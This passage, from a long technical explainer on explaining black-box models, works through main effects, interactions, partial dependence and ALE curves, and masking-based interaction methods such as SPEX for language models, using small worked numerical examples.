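The average of f is 0, so the constant is 0. When x₁ is 1, f averages (6 − 4)/2 = 1, which is the main effect of x₁ at that value. Subtracting both main effects from f leaves the interaction.

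The variances of the three parts are 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 14, the variance of f. The main effects therefore account for 5/14 of the variance, or about 36%, which is the model's *additive share*. No additive model, meaning a constant plus one function per input, can match f with an R² above 0.36. SHAP would hide this limit because it splits the interaction evenly between the inputs.

Even here, the formula alone doesn't determine the split between main effects and interactions. Köhler and colleagues point out that we can shift part of a main effect into an interaction without changing any prediction. In our example, we could make the main effect of x₁ equal to 0.5x₁ and the interaction 0.5x₁ + 3x₁x₂. To rule this out, we can require that an interaction contain nothing a main effect could express. With independent inputs, this requirement leaves only the version in the table.

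### Partial dependence curves

The most common way to draw the effect of one input is a partial dependence curve. To find its height for forest cover at 90%, we set forest cover to 90% for every stream in the data, leave the other inputs alone, and average the model's predictions. Repeating this at other values gives the whole curve:

PDⱼ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ with input j set to z)

In our example, setting x₁ to 1 gives predictions of 6 and −4, whose average is 1. Setting it to −1 gives an average of −1. The partial dependence curve of x₁ is therefore x₁, the same as its main effect.

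When the inputs are independent, the two agree once we subtract the curve's average. They also agree if the model is additive, even if its inputs are correlated, as Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) note in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. In other cases they can differ a lot.

If we set forest cover to 90% for a stream whose surroundings are 60% developed, the land cover adds up to 150%. The random forest will still return a prediction for this impossible combination, and the partial dependence curve will include it.

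*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) proposes a rule for choosing the terms under which a partial dependence curve always equals the main effect plus the constant. When inputs are correlated, however, the rule makes the main effects also depend on predictions for places that could not exist.

### Inputs that move together

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Only the first and last rows of the table can occur, so f is either 6 or 0. The product x₁x₂ is always 1, which turns the interaction 3x₁x₂ into a constant 3. If x is the shared value of the two inputs,

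f = 3 + 3x

The variance is now 9, and main effects account for all of it. The additive share has risen from 36% to 100%, even though the model is the same.

The part 3x also can't be attributed to any particular input. We can write it as x₁ + 2x₂, 3x₁, or 5x₁ − 2x₂, which give x₂ a positive effect, no effect, and a negative effect, respectively. All three match every case in the data exactly.

This can mislead anyone who wants to change one input. Suppose the explanation is 3 + 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ and both inputs start at −1. Raising x₂ alone to 1 increases the explanation's output from 0 to 3, but the model's prediction falls from 0 to −2. The explanation gets the direction of the change wrong even though its R² on the data is 1.

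Inputs that are only moderately correlated cause a milder version of the problem. Take a model that consists of the product x₁x₂, with two inputs that follow bell curves with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Since the inputs tend to move together, their product behaves a bit like a square. The closest additive function is

0.4x₁² + 0.4x₂² − 0.3

Together, the two U-shaped main effects account for 64% of the product's variance. They would account for none of it if the inputs were independent. The partial dependence curves are flat at any correlation, because x₂ averages 0 over the whole dataset. Both results are correct, even though they differ on whether there are main effects.

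When inputs are correlated, the variances of the separate terms also no longer add up to the total variance. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of x₁ + 2x₂ is 7, while its two parts have variances of 1 and 4. The remaining 2 comes from the covariance between the parts, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

The decomposition is therefore not unique without a rule for choosing the terms. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* lists several families of such rules.

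### Stacked orthogonality

In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed an influential rule that each interaction must be uncorrelated with every lower-order term built from the same inputs. For example, an interaction between forest and rainfall must be uncorrelated with the main effects of both forest and rainfall. Köhler and colleagues note that finding such terms takes heavy computation, even with a moderate number of inputs.

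Their alternative, *stacked orthogonality*, works on whole levels at a time. Level 1 contains the main effects, level 2 the pairs, and so on. The sum of all the terms at one level must be uncorrelated with the sum of all the terms below it. This makes the variances of the levels add up to the variance of the model, so each level has a definite share:

Iₖ = variance of the sum of level-k terms / variance of F

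I₁ is the additive share. Schmid and colleagues call I₁ + I₂ the model's degree of interpretability because people can plot the terms at those two levels.

The condition as written is too weak to settle the decomposition. In our example with independent inputs, we could keep x₁ as the only main effect and put 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂ into the interaction. These two parts are uncorrelated, so the condition holds, yet the additive share would be 1/14 instead of 5/14. The procedure that Köhler and colleagues use to calculate the terms is stricter and would not allow this. It has three steps:

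1. Collect a sample of inputs, such as the training data, and record the black box's prediction for each.
2. Fit a *neural additive model* to these predictions. This is a set of small neural networks, one for each term, whose outputs add up to the prediction.
3. Starting with the highest level, find everything in its terms that the lower networks could reproduce, and move it down. Then do the same for the next level.

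Suppose step 2 produced main effects of 0.5x₁ and 2x₂ and an interaction of 0.5x₁ + 3x₁x₂. Step 3 would move the 0.5x₁ from the interaction to the main effect of x₁, which gives the terms in our table. This takes matrix arithmetic but no further training.

Step 2 trains the networks until they match the black box almost perfectly on the sample. Such a close fit is acceptable here because the targets are the black box's own outputs rather than real outcomes, which contain noise.

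After step 3, the constant and the main effects form the additive function closest to the black box, as far as the small networks can represent it. I₁ is therefore the R² of the best additive surrogate and measures predictive fidelity. But the rule works on totals, so it doesn't provide a fair way to divide a main-effect total between two inputs that nearly always move together. The theory excludes the extreme case of two identical inputs by assuming that no term can be built from the others.

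Köhler and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial models with ten correlated inputs. Each model had three known main effects, three known pair interactions and one term that used all ten inputs. The table gives the average shares found with samples of 2,000 and 5,000 cases.

| Artificial model | I₁ (2,000) | I₂ (2,000) | I₁ (5,000) | I₂ (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.412 | 0.502 | 0.475 |
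| 2 | 0.924 | 0.073 | 0.921 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.980 | 0.019 |

The fitted main effects followed the true curves well, though they smoothed over some sharp bends. In the first model, where interactions mattered most, main effects and interactions together accounted for 92% of the variance with the smaller sample and 98% with the larger one. Almost all of the increase came from the interactions, so their share seems to need more data to estimate than the main effects' share does.

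The test shows that the calculation works, but it can't show that stacked orthogonality is the right rule, because Köhler and colleagues also used that rule to define the true curves.

The method is also hard to use with many inputs, because each added input roughly doubles the number of terms. Köhler and colleagues suggest choosing the effects of interest and combining all the others into one large final term.

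### What the stream decomposition found

Schmid and colleagues plot the stream model's fitted main effects for forest, development, barren land and precipitation. Each curve shows how many index points to add or subtract at each value of the input. In an invented example, a stream's prediction might start at an average of 55, add 6 for its forest, 4 for having little development, 1 for little barren land and 3 for other inputs, and subtract 2 for its rainfall, for a total of 67.

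The additive share was 0.908, so one curve per input reproduces about 91% of the variance in the forest's predictions. Random forests can combine their inputs in complicated ways, but this one does so relatively little on these data. The bike-rental network that Gkolemis and colleagues explained reached only about 70% before they split any curves.

The other 9% comes from pairs and larger combinations. The talk doesn't give their separate shares. With 9% of the variance unexplained, the curves' typical error is about 30% of the predictions' standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 15 points, the typical error would be about 4.5 points, which could easily move a borderline stream from FairGood to Poor.

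In the 2022 study, partial dependence curves had already shown lower predicted condition with more development and more agriculture. So had accumulated local effects (ALE) curves, a method introduced in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016). An ALE curve adds up the changes in prediction caused by small changes in an input. Each change is calculated only from streams that already have about that value of the input, which avoids most of the impossible streams. Köhler and colleagues object that ALE curves can bend even when the model is a plain linear formula.

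The same study used Friedman's H-statistic and found large overall interactions for forest, development and agriculture. This seems to conflict with an additive share of 91%, but the interactions may be large for those three inputs and still small compared with everything else in the model.

The two measures also treat correlated inputs differently. The H-statistic is based on partial dependence curves and counts anything they don't reproduce as interaction. For the product of two bell-curve inputs, these curves are flat, so the H-statistic would be 1, its maximum, even though I₁ is 0.64. Land-cover percentages are bound to be correlated, because more forest leaves less room for farms and towns. Schmid's main effects may therefore include some of what the H-statistic counted as interaction in the stream model.

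Managers can use the curves as a good summary of the model's predictions for streams like those in the data, where forest, farmland and towns vary together as they usually do. The curves are less reliable for showing what the model would predict if houses replaced farmland and nothing else changed. Like any surrogate, they describe only the model, so they are worth reading only if the model predicts stream condition well.

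### Choosing by least squares

Maximum Interpretation Decomposition (MID) starts from the match to the black box. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, present a package for the R programming language that calculates it. The user chooses the highest level to include, usually main effects alone or main effects and pairs. The software then finds the terms that make the squared difference from the black box as small as possible. Its score is the *uninterpreted variation ratio*:

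U = average squared difference from the black box / variance of the black box

U is 1 minus R², so lower is better. For f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂ with independent inputs, U is 9/14 with main effects alone and 0 once we include the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

If the user asks midr for main effects alone, the sum of these effects should be the same as under stacked orthogonality, because both methods then fit the closest additive function. Köhler and colleagues fit terms at every level and then move content down to lower levels, while midr fits only the levels the user requests and leaves the rest unexplained.

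MID also requires each pair term to average zero at every value of either input. This keeps main effects out of the interactions. With correlated inputs, several sets of terms may still match the black box equally well, and MID then picks the set with the smallest total of average squared sizes. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, it compares options such as these:

- 3x₁ has a total of 9.
- x₁ + 2x₂ has a total of 1 + 4 = 5.
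- 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ has a total of 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5.

The even split is the one used. It is reasonable because it treats identical inputs identically, but it is still a convention, and it produces the same explanation that predicted a rise from 0 to 3 when the model's output fell to −2.

More papers seem to be reporting how much of a model the low-order terms reproduce. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives a reconstruction R² for neural networks and boosted trees, first using only one-input terms, then adding two-input terms.

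### Two reference measures for one model

A decomposition also depends on what it compares each case with. *How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data* (Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2023) describes PRiSM, a method for yes-or-no classifiers that offers two choices. The Dirac measure compares each case with one reference point, the median of the data, while the Lebesgue measure averages over the values of the other inputs.

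Our small model shows how different the results can be. Suppose the reference point is x₁ = x₂ = 1, where f is 6. Changing x₁ alone to −1 lowers f to −2, a drop of 8. Changing x₂ alone lowers it to −4, a drop of 10. The two explanations of the case with both inputs at −1 are then:

| Part | Reference point (1, 1) | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 | 0 |
| x₁ = −1 | −8 | −1 |
| x₂ = −1 | −10 | −2 |
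| Interaction | 12 | 3 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are exact. The reference-point column suits a doctor who wants to know how a patient differs from a typical one, while the averages are better for describing how an input matters across all patients.

PRiSM calculates the one-input and two-input parts, then chooses which to keep using the lasso, a method that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero. In one test, Walters and colleagues generated data with nine inputs, of which the ideal classifier needed only one. The black box was a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw complicated boundaries between two classes. PRiSM kept 14 parts of this model with the Dirac measure and 7 with the Lebesgue measure.

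The two versions were almost equally accurate, with AUCs (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.671 and 0.672. A reader could get twice as many reasons for a prediction of nearly the same accuracy, depending on a choice that most users would never notice. The Dirac measure doesn't always produce the longer list. For boosted trees on another artificial dataset, it kept 6 components and the Lebesgue measure kept 8.

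AUC compares predictions with the true labels, so these figures don't show which version was more faithful to the support vector machine. Both versions scored slightly higher than the support vector machine, which had an AUC of 0.660. This suggests that the lasso removed some of the machine's mistakes, which a faithful explanation would have kept.

### Additive explanations of models that are not additive

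Many explanations omit interactions and show only one curve per input. Tan and colleagues studied what happens to the interactions in such explanations by comparing partial dependence, a global version of SHAP, a gradient-based method, and *distillation*, which fits an additive surrogate to the black box by least squares. Each method distributed the interactions among the curves differently. A model with interactions has no perfect additive explanation, so there is no single correct set of curves.

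They cite two examples of the practical effect. In hospital data, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that was involved in many interactions, changed significantly when other researchers moved the main effects out of the interaction terms. In simulated genetic data, different importance measures could identify the genes with the largest independent effects but gave different results for genes that acted in combination. This suggests that if an input has little interaction or correlation with others, its curve should look similar under any sensible method. If several methods draw clearly different curves for an input, it is unwise to rely on just one.

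Distilled explanations were generally the most accurate of the additive ones, which Tan and colleagues found unsurprising because distillation directly trains an explanation to match the black box. Explanations that modelled interactions, such as decision trees, tended to match it even more closely. However, machine learning practitioners in Tan and colleagues' user study made better use of the additive explanations. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in black boxes, which can be more accurate because nothing forces them to break down into small additive parts, but are hard to explain faithfully for the same reason.

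For the stream model, a reasonable compromise would be to show the curves and one heatmap for agriculture and development, since Maloney and colleagues found evidence that these two interact. Comparing the R² with and without the heatmap would show whether it improves the fit enough to justify the extra reading.

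## Language model outputs split into words and word interactions

The stream model's inputs are numbers, so its main effects are curves. A language model's input is text, and the simplest way to test part of a text without looking inside the model is to hide that part. We mask different parts of the text, record the model's output each time, and attribute the changes to words and groups of words.

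The output has to be a single number. For a model that sorts film reviews, it can be the score for "positive". For a model that writes answers, researchers usually take its answer to the full text and measure how likely the model is to give that same answer once parts are hidden. This measure treats the same answer in different words as a change. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of number as an open difficulty in explaining language models, along with the choice between words, sentences and whole documents as inputs.

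### Masking "not good"

Suppose a model gives these scores for "positive":

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| not good | −3 |
| (hidden) good | 4 |
| not (hidden) | −1 |
| (hidden) (hidden) | 0 |

Alone, "good" adds 4 and "not" subtracts 1. If the words acted separately, the phrase would score 3. It scores −3, so the interaction is −6:

−3 − 4 − (−1) + 0 = −6

This calculation compares everything with the fully masked text. We can also average over all four maskings. Let a be 1 when "not" is visible and −1 when it is hidden, and let b do the same for "good". Then

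score = −2a + 0.5b − 1.5ab

Here "good" has a small coefficient because it raises the score by 4 when "not" is hidden and lowers it by 2 when "not" is visible. The variances are 4 for "not", 0.25 for "good" and 2.25 for their interaction, so the additive share is 4.25/6.5, or about 65%.

### Translations and phrase trees

*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (2017) introduced SOCRAT, which explains a translation by linking input words to output words. SOCRAT uses a neural network to generate altered versions of a sentence, has the black box translate each one, and estimates how strongly each output word depends on each input word. It then divides the links into groups. If the black box translates "the white house" as "la maison blanche", one group might link "white" to "blanche" and another might link "the house" to "la maison", since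 the French article depends on the noun.

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), from *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018), builds a tree of phrases. It scores single words, then repeatedly joins neighbouring words into longer phrases, starting with those that interact most strongly. "Not good" might form early and later become part of "not good at all". Every phrase in the tree has a score, so a reader can start with the whole sentence and work down to single words.

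ACD needs access to the network's internals because it scores a phrase by tracking its contribution through each layer. The tree-building step would work with any method of scoring groups of words, including masking. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a later method that splits a text from the top down and works on any model. ACD also joins only neighbouring words, although words that matter together are often far apart.

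### Too many groups to list

A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible groups, counting the empty group that stands for the constant, and the same number of possible maskings. Two words give 4 groups, 20 give about a million, and 100 give more than 10³⁰. Even when groups are limited to five words, a 100-word text has about 79 million. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for earlier interaction methods at around 20 inputs.

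SPEX relies on sparsity, which means that nearly all groups of words have a term close to zero. If only a hundred terms matter, we can find them with fewer than 2ⁿ outputs, provided we choose the maskings well.

### How SPEX finds the groups

SPEX starts with 256 maskings that follow a random pattern. It uses the 256 outputs to calculate 256 totals, each of which sums the terms of a huge number of groups. Since few groups matter, many totals should contain only one large term.

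SPEX then identifies which group that term belongs to. It flips certain words in all 256 maskings, hiding them where they were visible and showing them where they were hidden. A group's term changes sign if the flip includes an odd number of its words. For example, if one total for "Her acting never fails to impress" contains a large term for the pair "never" and "fails", flipping "never" alone reverses the total's sign. Flipping both words, or only "acting", leaves the sign unchanged.

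Flipping each word in turn would identify any group, but it takes n rounds for n words. If the group is a single word among eight, three rounds are enough. We number the words from 0 to 7 in binary and use one round for each digit, flipping every word that has a 1 in that position. If the total changes sign in the first and third rounds but not the second, the word is 101, or number 5.

Larger groups need more flips. SPEX chooses them with a BCH code, a type of code used to correct errors in digital messages. The other terms in a total act as noise and can make some of the signs wrong. With the paper's settings, the code is guaranteed to recover a group if its number of words plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. For example, it can recover a three-word group even if two signs are wrong.

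Once SPEX has found a term, it subtracts that term from every total that includes it. This may leave another total with only one large term, so SPEX keeps searching until it finds nothing new. It uses three separate sets of 256 maskings because two groups that share a total in one set will probably fall into different totals in another.

For a text of 50 words, each set needs 35 flips as well as the original, so explaining just one output takes 3 × 256 × 36 = 27,648 queries. For a text of 1,000 words, it takes 43,008. The number of queries rises slowly with length, but it is high even for short texts.

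### Accuracy against single-word scores

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, using the small classifier DistilBERT, and on two sets of questions, DROP and HotpotQA, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The inputs for HotpotQA were whole sentences. The table gives the average R² on new random maskings.

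| Task | Inputs | Terms found | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
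| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

LIME is the fairer comparison, because SHAP isn't designed to predict the output for random maskings. SPEX beat LIME in every row, by 0.49 on short HotpotQA inputs but only 0.05 on the longer DROP paragraphs.

The perfect score on short reviews is weak evidence for SPEX, because a text of up to 14 words has fewer possible maskings than the number of queries SPEX uses, so SPEX could have tested nearly all of them. As texts got longer, SPEX found fewer terms and its R² fell, which probably means it missed more terms, not that long reviews are simpler.

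HotpotQA allows a partial check of the explanations because people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was between the three marked sentences. The check is only partial because a model could reach the answer some other way.

### Fitted trees in ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coded maskings with random ones. It fits a surrogate that predicts the language model's output from the list of visible words. The surrogate is a series of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. *ProxySPEX* then extracts the interactions from these trees.

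We can do this by hand for "not good". Suppose a tree splits first on "not" and then on "good":

- With "not" visible, the scores are −3 with "good" and −1 without. Their average is −2 and half their difference is −1.
- With "not" hidden, the scores are 4 and 0. Their average is 2 and half their difference is 2.

Half the difference between the two averages is −2, the coefficient for "not". The average of −1 and 2 is 0.5, the coefficient for "good". Half the difference between −1 and 2 is −1.5, the coefficient for the pair. These coefficients are the same as before.

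A tree picks one word at a time, so it finds a pair most easily when one of the two words also matters alone. ProxySPEX therefore assumes a hierarchy, in which interactions among larger groups of words come with effects from smaller groups inside them. To test this, Butler and colleagues listed the largest terms for a text, removed one word at a time from each group, and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. Suppose the list contains the constant, "never", "fails" and the pair "never … impress". The pair scores ½ because removing "impress" leaves "never", which is on the list, but removing "never" leaves "impress", which isn't. The other entries score 1, so the average is 7/8. On film reviews and image captions, the average was consistently above 80%.

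Some of that hierarchy comes from the way the formula is written. If a model adds 8 points only when two words are both visible, the formula is 2 + 2a + 2b + 2ab, which has single-word terms even though neither word has an effect alone. These terms help ProxySPEX because a tree can detect them and then find the pair.

Double negatives could be harder for the trees to find. Suppose a model scores 3 when "never" and "fails" are both visible or both hidden, and −3 when only one is visible. The formula is then 3ab. Splitting on either word first brings no improvement, so a tree has little to guide it to the pair. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do badly on functions made of five-word interactions, with no single-word effects or smaller interactions.

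Where the assumption holds, the savings are large. ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries on film reviews and on image captions, where the black box was CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. Across four tasks, it reproduced outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear formula with one coefficient per input. The budgets ranged from 4,096 to 16,384 queries for a text of 256 words. (For the question-answering tasks, the main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters and the appendix names one with 3 billion.)

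### A trolley problem with an easy answer

Kang and colleagues also explained a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small, now outdated commercial model. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, then asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time.

SHAP attributed the model's failure to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly changed the answers, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero.

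This is better evidence than an R², because the altered puzzles were ordinary English. A test that replaced only "pulling" and "lever" would make it stronger still. If that had also fixed the answers, the two trolleys would not have been needed.

The result was less dramatic for a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, which was right 11.8% of the time. SPEX pointed to words in the last sentence, which says that you haven't stretched yet, but deleting that sentence raised accuracy to only 20.8%.

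### The cost of finding interactions

ProxySPEX reports the interactions in its trees, which may differ from those in the language model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, ProxySHAP, meant to correct this. ProxySHAP also fits trees, but it can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the trees' values. If the trees give a pair −1.2 and the errors contain −0.3 for that pair, the corrected value is −1.5. On 54 datasets, including language tasks, ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the other methods tested.

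Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for texts of fewer than 30 words, because its noise can grow by a factor of about n, the number of words in the text, for every word added to a group. For longer texts, the number of queries should be far above n^(k−1) for groups of up to k words. A text of 1,000 words would need far more than a thousand queries for pairs and far more than a million for groups of three, so users with long texts will usually have to accept the trees' own interactions. The errors in those interactions are also hard to measure, because calculating the true interactions by trying every masking was feasible only up to 25 words.

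Even an ideal method needs a minimum number of queries. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat each masked query as a noisy message that carries limited information about the explanation. Picking out the 5 words that matter among 1,000 takes about 43 bits. If each query provides at most half a bit, no method can do it reliably with fewer than about 86 queries. Interactions require more queries, since picking out 100 pairs among 1,000 words takes about 1,370 bits by the same calculation. They also found that for some numbers of queries, an ideal method would succeed but regressions like LIME's still fail.

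Shortening the text first can save queries. *Focus-LIME* (2026) uses a cheap language model to discard irrelevant parts of a long contract, then applies LIME to the model of interest on the remaining text. On a test of whether the highest-ranked words affect GPT-4o's output, plain LIME scored 0 and Focus-LIME scored about 0.48. However, the cheap model may discard a clause that matters only in combination with one it keeps.

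Ignoring interactions can also make sense. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads, small components inside a language model, that matter most for arithmetic. A method that scored each head individually did about as well with 300 queries as ProxySPEX did with 500, but ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual budget and searched only three layers.

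### Masked text is unusual text

All these methods assume that a model's output on damaged text reflects how it handles normal text. Kang and colleagues replaced hidden words with a marker for an unknown word. A random masking hides about half the words, so in a 1,000-word review it almost never hides fewer than 450. An R² averaged over such maskings therefore gives almost no information about the fit on texts close to the original.

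Removal tests partly fill this gap. They hide only the words that an explanation ranks as most important and measure how much the output changes. SPEX and ProxySPEX generally did better than single-word methods on these tests, at least with enough queries. But *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out that removing words also creates inputs unlike any the model saw in training.

Another option is to replace hidden words with other words. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a language model fill the gaps so that every altered text is fluent. Half the altered texts are meant to keep the original label and half to change it. They compared the resulting word scores with the words people had marked as important in 150 examples. LIME-LLM beat LIME by 34% to 135% on the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. The gain was largest on judging whether sentences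 are grammatical, but LIME-LLM reached only 0.598 there, and random scores would get 0.5. The test also measures agreement with people rather than fidelity.

Fluent replacements also change what an interaction means. Suppose we replace "not" with "very" and "good" with "bad" instead of hiding them, and the model scores "very good" at 5, "not bad" at 2 and "very bad" at −5. The interaction in "not good" is then −3 − 5 − 2 + (−5) = −15, whereas masking gave −6. Both numbers are correct for their own comparison, as with PRiSM's two reference measures.

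### Accurate sums that are hard to read

With all 2ⁿ terms, the sum exactly reproduces any model's output on every masked text, just as our four terms reproduced four scores. A match is therefore informative only if a few terms are enough to produce it. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that sums of interactions closely matched language models' outputs across masked texts, but a close match doesn't show that the sums are short enough to read.

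ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to keep its accuracy on film reviews of 256 to 512 words. The terms are also awkward to interpret because, in the formula with a and b, the term for a five-word group depends on whether an odd or even number of its words are hidden.

We can convert these terms to a more natural kind, each of which applies only when all the words in its group are visible. The conversion multiplies a pair's term by 4, so the term for "not good" changes from −1.5 to −6. It multiplies the term for a group of five words by 32, so an error of 0.1 becomes 3.2. Kang and colleagues used the less natural form for their search because it does not magnify small errors.

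## Rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanation

SPEX and ProxySPEX fit a formula to a language model's outputs, so the formula can predict those outputs. Partial dependence curves and SHAP values are meant for people to read, and hardly anyone uses them to predict. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested explanations by using them to make predictions. If an explanation correctly describes how a model uses its inputs, adding up the effects it reports should roughly reproduce the model's predictions.

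### Adding up the effects

In the invented stream example, we started from an average of 55 and added or subtracted a few points for each input to get 67. Selbæk and Hammer do the same for every case in a test set. They read each input's effect off its curve, add the effects to the model's average prediction, and calculate the R² between these sums and the model's actual predictions. The curves come from training cases only, so the explanation is tested on new cases.

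Partial dependence already gives one curve per input, but SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time. To turn SHAP values for forest cover into a curve, we would sort the training streams by forest cover into 20 groups of equal size, average the SHAP values in each group, and join the averages with straight lines. LIME gives slopes, so we would first convert them to contributions. If its slope for a stream is 0.2 points per percentage point of forest, and the stream has 30 percentage points more forest than average, the forest contributes 6 points. We would then average these contributions in the same way.

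The only thing fitted to the model's predictions is a constant that sets the average. A flexible learner trained on the curve readings would probably match the model better, but its score would depend on the learner as well as the explanation, because the learner could relearn interactions that the curves don't contain or correct a curve that is three times too high. Selbæk and Hammer see this problem in an earlier method by Pruthi and colleagues, which measures how much a student model gains from seeing explanations during training.

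They also warn against the shortcut of predicting a new case by averaging the total SHAP values of similar training cases. Those totals don't depend on how SHAP divides the credit among features, so invented values with the right totals would get the same score.

### Accumulated local effects

The fourth method in the comparison is accumulated local effects (ALE), which the stream researchers also used. Drawing an ALE curve takes four steps:

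1. Divide the training cases into intervals by their value of the input, with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case, get two predictions from the model, one with the input at the lower edge of its interval and one with it at the upper edge. Leave the other inputs alone and subtract the first prediction from the second.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, then shift the whole curve so that it averages zero.

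Before the shift, the curve's height at the top of interval m is

Σₖ₌₁ᵐ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [F(upper edge of k, other inputs of i) − F(lower edge of k, other inputs of i)]

where the inner sum runs over the nₖ cases in interval k. If the average differences in the first three intervals are 2, 3 and 1, the curve rises to 2, then 5, then 6. ALE needs only two predictions per case, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

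*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* shows the benefit with 200 cases in which two inputs were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². A decision tree fitted to these cases gave predictions that were much too high when x₁ was small and x₂ was large, a combination the data didn't contain. The partial dependence curve for x₁ included those predictions in its averages, so it was badly wrong at small values of x₁. The ALE curve stayed close to the true straight line.

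### Why summed partial dependence curves can be the best possible

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the inputs are independent, the average prediction plus the centred partial dependence curves is the closest additive function to the model. The underlying result was already known, and the proof is short:

1. With independent inputs, the partial dependence curve at a value z gives the average prediction among cases where the input equals z.
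2. Subtract the sum of the curves and the constant from the model, and call the remainder r. Among cases where input j equals z, the model averages μ + cⱼ(z), where μ is the average prediction and cⱼ is the centred curve. The curve for j contributes cⱼ(z) and the other curves average zero, so r averages zero.
3. Since this holds at every value of every input, r is uncorrelated with any function of one input, and so with any sum of such functions.
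4. Any other additive function differs from the sum of the curves by some additive function h. Its average squared error is the average of (r − h)², which equals the average of r² plus the average of h², because r and h are uncorrelated. It cannot be smaller than the average of r².

When the inputs are independent, the summed curves' score exactly equals the model's additive share. A low score therefore means the model relies on interactions, not that the curves are inaccurate.

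### Correlated inputs and the refitting check

The proof fails at its first step when inputs are correlated. Take the product x₁x₂ again, with two bell-curve inputs that have a correlation of 0.5. The constant is 0.5, and each method gives x₂ the same curve as x₁:

| Method | Curve for x₁ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 |
| ALE | 0.25x₁² − 0.25 | 0.55 |
| SHAP, averaged by the value of x₁ | 0.25x₁² − 0.25 | 0.55 |
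| Closest additive function | 0.4x₁² − 0.4 | 0.64 |

ALE produces the U-shape because a small rise in x₁ changes the product by x₂ times that rise, and x₂ averages 0.5x₁ at a given x₁. Adding up these slopes gives 0.25x₁². The 2016 ALE paper gives a curve twice as high, apparently by mistake. SHAP credits x₁ with half the product, minus 0.25. Since the product averages 0.5x₁² at a given x₁, this credit averages 0.25x₁² − 0.25, which has the same U-shape.

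The scores can also fall below zero. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs that are always equal, either all 1 or all −1. The model's output then equals their shared value, x. Each partial dependence curve is also x, because the other two inputs always multiply to 1. The three curves add up to 3x, so the sum is off by 2 every time and the score is −3. Multiplying each curve by a third would make the sum equal the model's output.

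This suggests a check for correlated inputs. We choose a coefficient for each curve by least squares on the training data and measure how much the score improves on the test data. If the inputs are independent, the theorem implies that the score should not improve beyond noise.

Selbæk and Hammer tried this on synthetic data with known correlations. With independent inputs, refitting changed the partial dependence score by at most 0.4% for neural networks, boosted trees and support vector machines, and lowered it by 1.5% to 4.1% for random forests. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.85, refitting raised the score by 59% for neural networks, 38% for support vector machines, 7.1% for boosted trees and 3.9% for random forests. They suspect that trees gain less because their predictions for impossible combinations of inputs stay within the range learned from real cases, but they didn't test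 this.

A gain from refitting is evidence that the inputs are correlated, but they can still be correlated when refitting gives no gain. In the product example, the partial dependence curves are flat, so no coefficient can improve them. An additive model would also show no gain, however strongly its inputs were correlated.

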